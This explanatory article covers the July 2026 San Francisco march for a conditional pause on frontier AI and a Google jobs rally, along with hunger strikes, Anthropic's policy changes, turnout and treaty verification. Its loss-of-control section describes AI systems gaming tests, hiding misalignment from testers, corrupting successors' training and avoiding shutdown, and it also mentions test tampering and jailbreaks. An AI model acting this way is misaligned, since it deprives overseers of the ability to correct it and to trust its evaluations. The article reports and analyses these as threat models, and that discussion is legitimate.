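# Fears for humanity and fears for jobs in the Bay Area AI protests of July 2026

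## Background to the July 2026 protests

In July 2026 two protests about artificial intelligence took place within a week of each other in the San Francisco Bay Area, the first mainly about the danger that AI could escape human control and the second mainly about jobs. On Saturday 11 July hundreds of people marched from the headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to the offices of two rival developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to protest against the race to build ever more powerful systems, Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* for the news site Mission Local. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that Google employees rallied on the company's campus in Mountain View on Thursday 16 July and delivered a petition for protection against layoffs, which 4,500 employees had signed.

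The two protests came from separate campaigns. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organised the rally, dates its campaign to January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people. The campaign behind the march began with a hunger strike by three men in September 2025 and included one march in San Francisco before July 2026.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at least as capable as the best built so far. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one at the time of the protests. The pause the marchers called for would have stopped the building of models stronger than these but left chatbots already on sale available.

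*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an engineered pandemic that leaves no survivors. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader term that covers any harm on a very large scale, including a pandemic that killed fifty million people and then ended. AI companies mostly write about catastrophic risk, though they may have the most extreme cases in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the term to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

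*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. For example, a company that wants a model to write working software might train it by rewarding any program that passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to tamper with the tests. Misalignment alone need not be a disaster, because a programmer who notices the tampering can fix it.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems they have built. A simple case would be a model that had copied itself onto computers its developer could not reach. Anthropic describes a subtler route in its policy, in which AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

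*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and training their successors, which speeds up further progress. If one model cuts the time needed to build the next from a year to six months, and that one cuts it to three, the people in charge have less time to check each successive system. Anthropic sets its warning threshold at a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The company reasons that past this point, the other threats it has identified could all develop very quickly.

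This last idea is central to the marchers' case. Michaël Trazzi, the campaign's most visible organiser, told a television reporter in March 2026 that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself was a danger to the human race, "especially human extinction" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). His argument does not depend on AI's effect on employment. Connecting fears for humanity to fears for jobs requires a separate argument, because a perfectly aligned model under its owner's full control could still put a software engineer out of work, and a model that took nobody's job could in principle still be dangerous.

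### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Three men fasted for different lengths of time, so no single figure for the length of "the hunger strike" is accurate for all three.

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. When a reporter interviewed him on 13 September for The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he had gone thirteen days without food and planned to continue until Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to meet him.

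Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his hunger strike a few days after Reichstadter, outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted his opening statement on the web forum LessWrong on 6 September. On Thursday 11 September, Trazzi announced that he had stopped after about six days, following a fainting episode and on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had started alongside him in London, was still fasting two days later and compared notes with Reichstadter by video call. Trazzi, who later led the marches, had the shortest fast of the three, and the two-week figure refers to Reichstadter's.

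Their demands also differed. Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers and staff to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and to use the company's resources to end the global race through international negotiation. He also wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to put other people's lives at risk. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. The San Francisco Standard attributes this conditional request to both men, but the demands it reports from Reichstadter himself did not include that condition.

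Reichstadter's first demand would have required a company to give up its place in the market whatever its rivals did. A company could meet Trazzi's request with one sentence, and would give up nothing until everyone else had agreed. Protesters made the same request, under the name *conditional pause*, at every later protest in the campaign.

Jobs were a minor concern in these protests. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter on 12 September and was considering her own fast, listed job displacement among her worries, along with data privacy and the energy that data centres consume. Neither Reichstadter nor Trazzi included it in his demands. The protests were also not yet led by tech employees. Of the three men, The San Francisco Standard mentions a background in AI only for Trazzi, and Reichstadter's previous hunger strike, in 2022, had been about the climate.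 Anthropic had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Five months later Anthropic gave the campaign both a grievance and a better argument. The company had first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risk, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place, or to pause development and deployment until it did. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

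Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the level of danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic therefore kept a list of things it would do regardless of other companies, and moved the more demanding safeguards to a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it would promote but "cannot commit to following" by itself.

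In the announcement that accompanied the new text, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Politics in Washington had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND had judged that its highest security standard, meant to keep the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

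Anthropic gave up less than the headline suggests, if Williams and Freund are right. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in the first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it considerably, so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

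Still, Williams and Freund count the change as a real loss. A public promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and pausing would have been a strong signal to governments that something was wrong. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction, and they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

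The new policy still committed Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, all competitors with similarly capable models can already make such a case, and Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless, which is the situation the company expected to face.

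The organisers of the San Francisco marches told their supporters that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment. Williams and Freund also use the word "dropped", and it is fair, but "quietly" is wrong because Anthropic published the new policy and a long defence of it on the day it came into force. In that defence, Anthropic argued that it could not stop alone because other companies would carry on. This made Trazzi's request harder to dismiss, since it raised the question of whether Anthropic would stop if the others did.

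Anthropic kept revising the policy through the spring and summer. The changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after February, the last dated 8 July, three days before the march.

### The march of 21 March 2026

Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, put that question to three companies on Saturday 21 March. According to its invitation (Stop The AI Race, 2026), the march would begin with a rally and speeches at Anthropic at noon, go south to OpenAI and then west to Elon Musk's company xAI, and end with a celebration in Dolores Park at four. Its one demand was that the chief executive of each company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same.

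The organisers left DeepMind off the route. They explained that Hassabis had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been their main request outside his offices the previous September. They also reported that Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. Both remarks fall well short of a commitment, and Amodei's was hypothetical, since OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers are also in the race. But the organisers could quote them as evidence that the people they wanted to persuade did not find a pause absurd. By July they had put Google DeepMind back on the route.

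Turnout is uncertain. Campbell, reporting for the local television station ABC7, saw "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, where the march began. The organisers' event page lists 189 people as having gone. That count comes from online registrations, so it can include people who signed up but stayed at home, and it leaves out anyone who came without registering or used the organisers' separate anonymous sign-up page. A crowd of between several dozen and about two hundred fits both sources. It was much larger than the earlier protest by three men on folding chairs, and probably smaller than the crowd in July.

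The White House had just released a framework for national AI legislation, and President Trump was encouraging Congress to limit AI companies' liability while strengthening protections for children. That may help explain why the marchers addressed chief executives rather than lawmakers, although Trazzi had made the same choice six months earlier. Layoffs and job losses were still absent from both the invitation and Campbell's report, so on this evidence the March event was a protest about extinction and the companies' broken or weakened promises.

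### The weeks before the July protests

In June the US government showed that it could take a frontier model out of use, though not for the reasons that worried the marchers. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American users, whom Anthropic also cut off by 13 June to be sure of complying. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their restrictions. In late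 June the administration let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). The episode ended ten days before the march. The order addressed people's misuse of finished models and left Anthropic free to keep building stronger ones, which the marchers wanted it to pause.

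On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 40 experts, with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This addressed the marchers' own fear more directly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophe, either on their own or through human misuse (Business Standard, 2026). He gave no probability, and only the first risk, harm that AI causes on its own, concerns loss of control. His statement lends weight to the marchers' claim that nobody can currently vouch for the safety of what the companies are building, but it does not settle how likely the worst outcome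 is or whether a pause would prevent it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

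## The 11 July march: organisers, turnout and slogans

### Date and route

Stop the AI Race first planned its second San Francisco march for Saturday 27 June. On the original event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) called it "Part 2" and told supporters "We're going bigger this time!" The route was the same as for the March protest, starting at Anthropic's office at 500 Howard Street. The organisers addressed their question to Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but the route passed Musk's xAI and not Hassabis's company.

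By July the organisers had postponed the march by two weeks and changed the route to match the question, starting at OpenAI, going on to Anthropic and finishing at Google DeepMind. One copy of the event page, also under the name of Stop The AI Race (2026), had the new date but the old meeting point. It also gave the start time as seven in the evening, when the march would already have been over. That time is probably noon in San Francisco converted to Universal Time.

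Four days before the march, Trazzi announced in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the event, which he was now calling The AI Protest, would run from noon to four. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety.) In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, on the same forum, Mehta (2026) had given the finishing time as three o'clock and promised speeches at all three companies, with a police escort "the entire time".

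The novelist Robin Sloan joined the march and described it the next day in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). Sloan writes that people gathered outside OpenAI and walked in the middle of the street, past a San Francisco Giants baseball game at Oracle Park, to Anthropic's headquarters beside the Transbay transit centre. Hunter photographed them crossing the Fourth Street drawbridge behind a long "STOP THE AI RACE" banner. The march included a protest robot and a marching band, and Sloan wondered who had paid for the band. Sloan's account ends at Anthropic, but Hunter reports that the march also went to Google DeepMind.

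Trazzi expected three people who had spoken in March to speak again: Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone; David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the campaign group Evitable; and Will Fithian, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Trazzi also hoped to add speakers from other groups in the coalition. These were plans, and Sloan, who describes the robot and the banners, does not report any of the speeches.

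### Turnout

Trazzi expected about 200 people. This was a modest forecast for a march that was supposed to be bigger than the last one, since Futurism and exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'* (2026) had both put the crowd at the March protest at nearly 200. On the day, Hunter reported "hundreds" and Sloan "low hundreds". Other figures range from more than 100 to about 400.

The group's next reported rally was far smaller. About two dozen people protested outside the annual conference of the software company Salesforce on 17 September, Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

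| Event | Who gave the figure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Campbell | dozens | reporter, outside Anthropic |
| 21 March | Futurism, exchange4media | nearly 200 | news reports on the whole protest |
| 11 July | Trazzi | about 200 | organiser's forecast, four days earlier |
| 11 July | Hunter | hundreds | photographer at the march |
| 11 July | Sloan | low hundreds | participant, writing the next day |
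| 17 September | Torrez | about two dozen | local television report |

For July, a crowd of between 200 and 400 fits all of these figures. "More than 100" is only a minimum, and "hundreds" implies at least 200. The lower half of the range is more likely, because Sloan supported the march and was pleased by the size of the crowd, so he had little reason to understate it. Trazzi wrote his figure of 200 before anyone had turned up, so it does not count as an observation, and later reports of 200 may repeat it.

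Crowd estimates also depend on where the observer stands. One of Hunter's captions mentions "dozens" of protesters with signs in front of OpenAI, though the article puts the total in the hundreds. The same effect could explain the gap between the March estimates of "dozens" and "nearly 200". The July march was probably larger, but perhaps not by much if the higher March figure is right.

The fall to two dozen people in September is easier to see, though that rally was held on a Thursday morning, when many people are at work. Mehta's post cites a book that offers another possible explanation, Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas*. It argues that digital tools let movements assemble enormous marches quickly without the organisation that sustained older movements, so a campaign can be fragile even when it draws a big crowd. The July march drew only a few hundred people, and one poorly attended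 rally does not prove the argument. Still, the September turnout is a reason to doubt that the July march showed lasting strength.

### The organising groups

Trazzi wrote that 13 groups would take part. He did not list them, and the evidence for each group's role varies a good deal.

Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, is the only clear organiser. It published the event page and set the demand for a conditional pause. In September Trazzi also announced a march to City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within San Francisco.

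Evitable was connected to the march through Krueger. Its name is "inevitable" without the prefix, and it campaigns on the idea that the public can still refuse the future that AI companies are planning.

PauseAI wants governments to agree a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. One of Hunter's photographs shows protesters holding a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters. The group's supporters were therefore very likely there, but the banner is weaker evidence that PauseAI helped to run the event. Futurism names PauseAI among the groups whose members marched in March, along with QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT.

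Stop AI has a confusingly similar name but makes a much stronger demand. It wants the government to shut OpenAI down immediately, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The organisers of the July march asked instead for a promise that OpenAI could keep while staying in business. In a press release for a protest at OpenAI's office, Stop AI (2025) listed Guido Reichstadter, the hunger striker who later told Anthropic to stop unconditionally, as one of its three co-founders. The difference between his demand and Trazzi's was therefore also a difference between two organisations.

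It is unclear whether Stop AI, QuitGPT or another group called AI Action helped to organise the July march. Trazzi's notice does not name any of them. Some of their members may well have come, since the march was open to everyone and started outside the building where Stop AI had been protesting for at least a year.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers endorsed the march, giving the backing of organised labour to a campaign that had grown out of AI safety circles. The endorsement fits Mehta's expectation that nurses would be in the crowd, but it does not show how many members marched, and the union represents hospital and clinic staff, not programmers.

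Before the march, Trazzi warned his readers not to expect a crowd like themselves. He quoted Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people worried about AI, as saying that participants were "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". The "conspiracy" is a joke about the overlapping communities of effective altruists and rationalists (people interested in reasoning well), where much of the early worry about AI developed. Alexander's split is a rough impression, and nobody surveyed the crowd to check it. But it does show that the organisers wanted a coalition and knew that some of its members would come with other complaints.

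### The slogans

The protesters' signs made several different claims, and a person could accept one of them and reject the rest.

The bluntest slogans were about extinction. One sign outside OpenAI read "Pls do not kill me", and a protester in a dinosaur costume made a similar point. Stop AI's slogan in 2025 had been "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The joking tone was not new. Trazzi's favourite signs from March, which exchange4media reproduced, included "Stop the race it's paws-ible". The invitation to the July march encouraged people to bring their dogs, and Sloan found the mood "goofy and polite". Such jokes make a frightening idea easier to approach, but they don't give passers-by a reason to believe it.

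Another of the March signs, "Your safety plan will fail", was aimed at the companies' methods. Someone who had read Anthropic's own account of how imprecise its tests had become could agree with the sign without expecting anyone to die.

The main banner carried the slogan "Stop the AI race", which presents competition as the problem. On this view, company leaders may be sincere about the danger and still make it worse, because each expects the others to carry on. Anthropic had said much the same in February when it explained why it could not promise to stop alone. The slogan also appeals to people who are unsure about extinction. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this one had a specific demand that the companies could meet. He argued that a technology that nobody fully understands, with profound effects on the economy and on people's minds, deserves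 years of deliberation rather than the weeks it is getting. He thought a pause worthwhile "even if the danger isn't as existential" as the most worried people imagine.

The slogan on the blue banner, "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE", meant that the technology's arrival depends on what people do. If it didn't, protest would be pointless. Sloan took this further than anyone else who wrote about the day. He wrote that "a machine god has already taken over this planet, and it's called the market" if people cannot choose how to develop and deploy a powerful technology.

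The usual reply to this slogan is that nobody can stop a technology that several rich companies and at least two powerful countries want. That is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that binds all those companies and countries. The main dispute is then whether such an agreement is possible.

The marchers could all walk behind that banner's rejection of inevitability, but they disagreed about existing AI. Sloan did not want to outlaw language models, and thought businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the ones that already exist. Mehta expected the march to include people who never use AI, and they would have disagreed with Sloan about what should happen to ChatGPT.

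### The argument about loss of control

Trazzi's own explanation of the danger, that AI could automate AI research and improve itself, was about loss of control. Several steps separate a self-improving system from human extinction, and neither a placard nor a television interview has room for them. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company builds a system that can do AI research by itself. It can propose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result.
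2. The company sets the system to work on its own successor. A company that refused would fall behind, so all of them do it. The system soon produces more work than the staff can read, and they check less and less of it.
3. One generation of the system is misaligned, and nobody notices. Staff judge it mainly by how it behaves in tests, and a model that has learned to look good to its testers can pass the same tests as one that is safe.
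4. The misaligned system helps to train and test the next one. The fault can then pass into a more capable model.
5. The system avoids correction. It does not need to hate people for this. Almost any goal is harder to achieve for a system that people have switched off or retrained, so avoiding both is useful to it whatever it pursues.
6. The system is capable enough to succeed, and people can no longer shut it down. Whether they survive now depends on whether its goals leave them the land, energy and food they need.

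The first two steps determine the speed. Sceptics point out that AI research needs computer chips as well as ideas. A laboratory that gained ten thousand tireless researchers but no more chips would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. If progress speeds up only a little, staff have more time to catch mistakes, and the later steps become less likely.

The third step depends on how good the tests are. Developers do catch misaligned behaviour and can try to correct the faults they find, but they may miss others, and a company's record of finding faults cannot show how many are left. Better methods for looking inside a model, as well as at its behaviour, would weaken this step more than anything else on the list.

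One can also doubt the fifth step, because a model that finishes a task and stops has no long-term goal to protect. The standard answer is that companies are training AI to work alone on increasingly long projects, because customers will pay for this, and that an AI system that keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles may come to treat human intervention as another obstacle.

The last step, from loss of control to extinction, is the largest. A system that nobody could switch off might do limited damage, or none. The argument that it would kill everyone also depends on the system being very powerful and having goals that conflict with human survival. Many people who accept the earlier steps do not accept this one.

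The protesters argued that even a modest risk of extinction is too high for a private company to take on everyone else's behalf. KQED reports that Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who has estimated a 20% chance that forms of AI now in development could "wipe us out". His figure is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and other experts give far lower numbers. But someone who put the chance at 2% could still find the AI race unacceptable.

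Futurism quotes Trazzi telling reporters in March that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real. Their statements show that the idea isn't confined to activists, but they are weaker evidence of how big the risk is. Chief executives benefit when people believe their products are enormously powerful, and those who do take the danger seriously have mostly concluded that a careful company should stay in the race.

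A pause on stronger models would act on the first two steps by keeping companies from building the system that automates research, or at least delaying it. It would not affect existing products, so someone who accepts Trazzi's argument can march against OpenAI and still use ChatGPT without contradicting themselves.

### Jobs, energy and the people in the crowd

None of these slogans is about jobs, energy or housing. But the campaign had added jobs to its case since the March invitation, which did not mention them. Mehta told readers that the march was for a conditional pause because of three dangers. The first was that advanced AI could lead to "the value of human labor going to zero". The second was the concentration of power and *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture. The third was catastrophic and existential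 risks.

This claim goes much further than a complaint about layoffs. A programmer laid off by Google can look for another job, but if human labour had no value, no employer would have a reason to hire that programmer. In the post, Mehta did not ask any company for severance pay or a halt to redundancies.

Mehta also told readers to expect marchers with other concerns, including data centres' water use, sexual abuse images of children, and child suicide. Together with Alexander's remark about "anti-data-center-type groups", this suggests that the environmental costs of AI brought a fair number of people to the march. Mehta treated their concerns as part of building a coalition, separate from what the protest was "about".

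There is little evidence that tech workers joined this march, although some headlines about the July protests described them joining both causes. Hunter calls the participants "people" and "protesters", and Sloan gives no occupations. Mehta expected nurses, artists and climate advocates, and addressed much of the post to employees of the companies on the route, but this shows only whom the organisers hoped to attract. Trazzi expected three speakers to return: two people from AI campaign and research groups, and a university professor.

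The best support for the headlines comes from the earlier march. Futurism, citing the news site FirstPost, says that former tech workers took part in March alongside researchers and members of activist groups. exchange4media describes that crowd as researchers, academics and AI safety advocates. Because the July march was in San Francisco and drew several hundred people, some current tech workers probably joined it. That would not mean that tech workers mobilised as a group, and the July accounts don't indicate that people marched as colleagues from a particular company or trade.

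### Nonviolence after the April attacks

The organisers had a particular reason to stress that the march would be peaceful, because there had been attacks on Altman's San Francisco home in April. On 14 April a defendant appeared in court in the city in a case that KQED labelled "OpenAI Fire Arrest". Two days later, in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) warned in the business magazine Fortune that the backlash was "starting to turn violent".

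Trazzi's group promised "a peaceful, nonviolent march" and told supporters to bring their families. Mehta described the march as "fully legal and nonviolent" and mentioned the police escort in the opening lines of the post, before any argument about AI. Stop AI, whose demands were more extreme, had made a similar promise before the attacks, saying in July 2025 that it would protest peacefully outside OpenAI.

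A movement that says a company may be about to kill everyone has to explain why violence against that company would be wrong, because a frightened person might take the claim as permission. The organisers could answer on ordinary moral grounds, and also on practical ones, since they were asking Altman for a public promise and needed him to feel able to give one. Mehta's reading list includes a study by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which found nonviolent campaigns roughly twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Most of those campaigns were trying to bring down governments or end occupations, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to a campaign that wants a promise from three companies, but it doesn't support the view that violence would work better.

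Mehta warned in the post that some marchers would probably shout "Fuck OpenAI" or "Quit Your Job", and asked readers who disliked such chants to come anyway, because if they stayed at home "the noise is all that's left".

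## The demand for a conditional pause

As Sloan recorded it, the demand was that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same", a condition that requires evidence that the others have stopped. Before the march, Trazzi had asked the companies to stop developing more powerful models if every other major AI company "(and China)" did so too. That wording made it explicit that American companies would not have to stop while Chinese ones carried on.

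The pause would halt the training of models larger or more general than the best existing ones. Existing models would stay on sale, so employers could keep using them to replace staff. Developers of narrow systems, such as self-driving software, could also continue their work, as could researchers working to prevent misalignment. The demand doesn't list these exceptions, but they follow because it names only frontier models.

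Some work is hard to classify as inside or outside a pause. Developers can make a finished model much stronger by training it further, so they could get around a pause that covered only new models. Alignment researchers may also want a more capable model to test their ideas on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay its in-house Anthropic Institute released on 4 June 2026, says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the marchers' sentence covers only the trigger.

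### A worked example

Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to race or pause. The payoffs below are invented numbers that combine a company's profits with its chance of avoiding a disaster. Higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **A pauses** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

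If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both get 1, when they could each have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

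Now suppose each company can sign a pledge to pause that binds only when both have signed. If B doesn't sign, both companies race and A gets 1 whether or not it signs. If B does sign, A gets 3 by signing, because that starts the pause, but only 1 by refusing, because both keep racing. A therefore has nothing to lose by signing, as long as B keeps its word.

B might not. Once both have signed, either company could train a new model in secret. Say that a cheat who gets caught earns 1, because the other company goes back to racing, and a cheat who gets away with it earns 4. If the chance of detection is *p*, the cheat can expect

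*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*.

An honest company earns 3. A cheating company would earn the same on average when *p* is one third and less when *p* is higher, so inspectors would not have to catch every cheat to deter cheating.

That threshold depends heavily on how much an undetected cheat earns. If a secret lead in AI were worth 10, inspectors would need a 78% chance of catching a cheat. If governments then imposed penalties that left a caught cheat with minus 5, a 47% chance would be enough. Detection also has to come early, since a company caught after finishing its model may keep most of the advantage.

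The honest company risks more than these sums show. If B cheats undetected, A gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had by never signing. Signing is therefore safe only if A can check what B is doing.

### Who stops first

A badly worded pledge could fail even if everyone were honest. Suppose A promises to pause once B has paused, and B promises to pause once A has. Both could then go on training forever without breaking their promises.

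The marchers' phrase "does the same" allows this deadlock because it could mean either that the other companies have stopped or that they have made the same commitment. If the commitments trigger the pause, no company has to stop first. For example, the companies could sign an agreement under which all of them stop thirty days after the last one signs. Trazzi seems to have had something like this in mind in March, when he told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

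*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar arrangement for individual researchers. Each would promise to stop working on advancing AI for a minimum number of months, but only if enough employees at every frontier lab signed the same promise. A researcher could sign without fear of being the only one to stop.

A pause could also start when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, proposes that the model's developer then pause some of its research, and that other developers pause related work once they learn of the result. A company that sees no reason to stop today would be more likely to accept this. But the plan depends on tests that reliably identify dangerous models, and Anthropic's had proved too imprecise for that.

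### How outsiders could check

The most detailed answer to the problem of cheating comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group Soares belongs to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to do it safely.

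The draft treaty limits computation because computation is easier to measure than intelligence. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted.

The treaty's limits are stricter than the marchers' demand, which was only to halt progress beyond the current frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the treaty, its owner could keep running it but could not train another model on that scale, even though stronger models already exist.

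To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and data on electricity use. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

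The draft tolerates a group that small because it would take too long to train a frontier model. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. Anyone secretly training a frontier model in a reasonable time would need thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

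But a fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 81 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which the team acknowledges is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Coalition members would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The team thinks this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

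Much of the technology that would make such checks cheap and discreet is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals of this kind rely on tools governments cannot yet depend on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company has kept to the rules. Scher and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. That could work sooner, but it would require letting foreign inspectors into some of the world's most commercially sensitive buildings.

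The team also acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, forgo useful applications and hurt financial markets, and that it might last for decades. Because the political will for it did not exist in late 2025, the team also describes a gradual version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. A public pledge by chief executives could help start such a process, but it could not replace the treaty, because chief executives such as Altman have no power to send inspectors into data centres in China.

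### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a pause would hand the lead to China. This is true of a pause by American companies alone, which Scher and colleagues estimate might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The marchers' demand avoids this problem, since no American company would have to stop until its Chinese rivals stopped too. But China might never agree, in which case the pledge would never take effect.

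Supporters of a pause reply that rivals have limited dangerous weapons before. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those for nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the race can't slow down and describes Anthropic's version of the idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic largely agrees that this would be difficult. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but adds that such regimes took decades to build and says, "We don't have that long".

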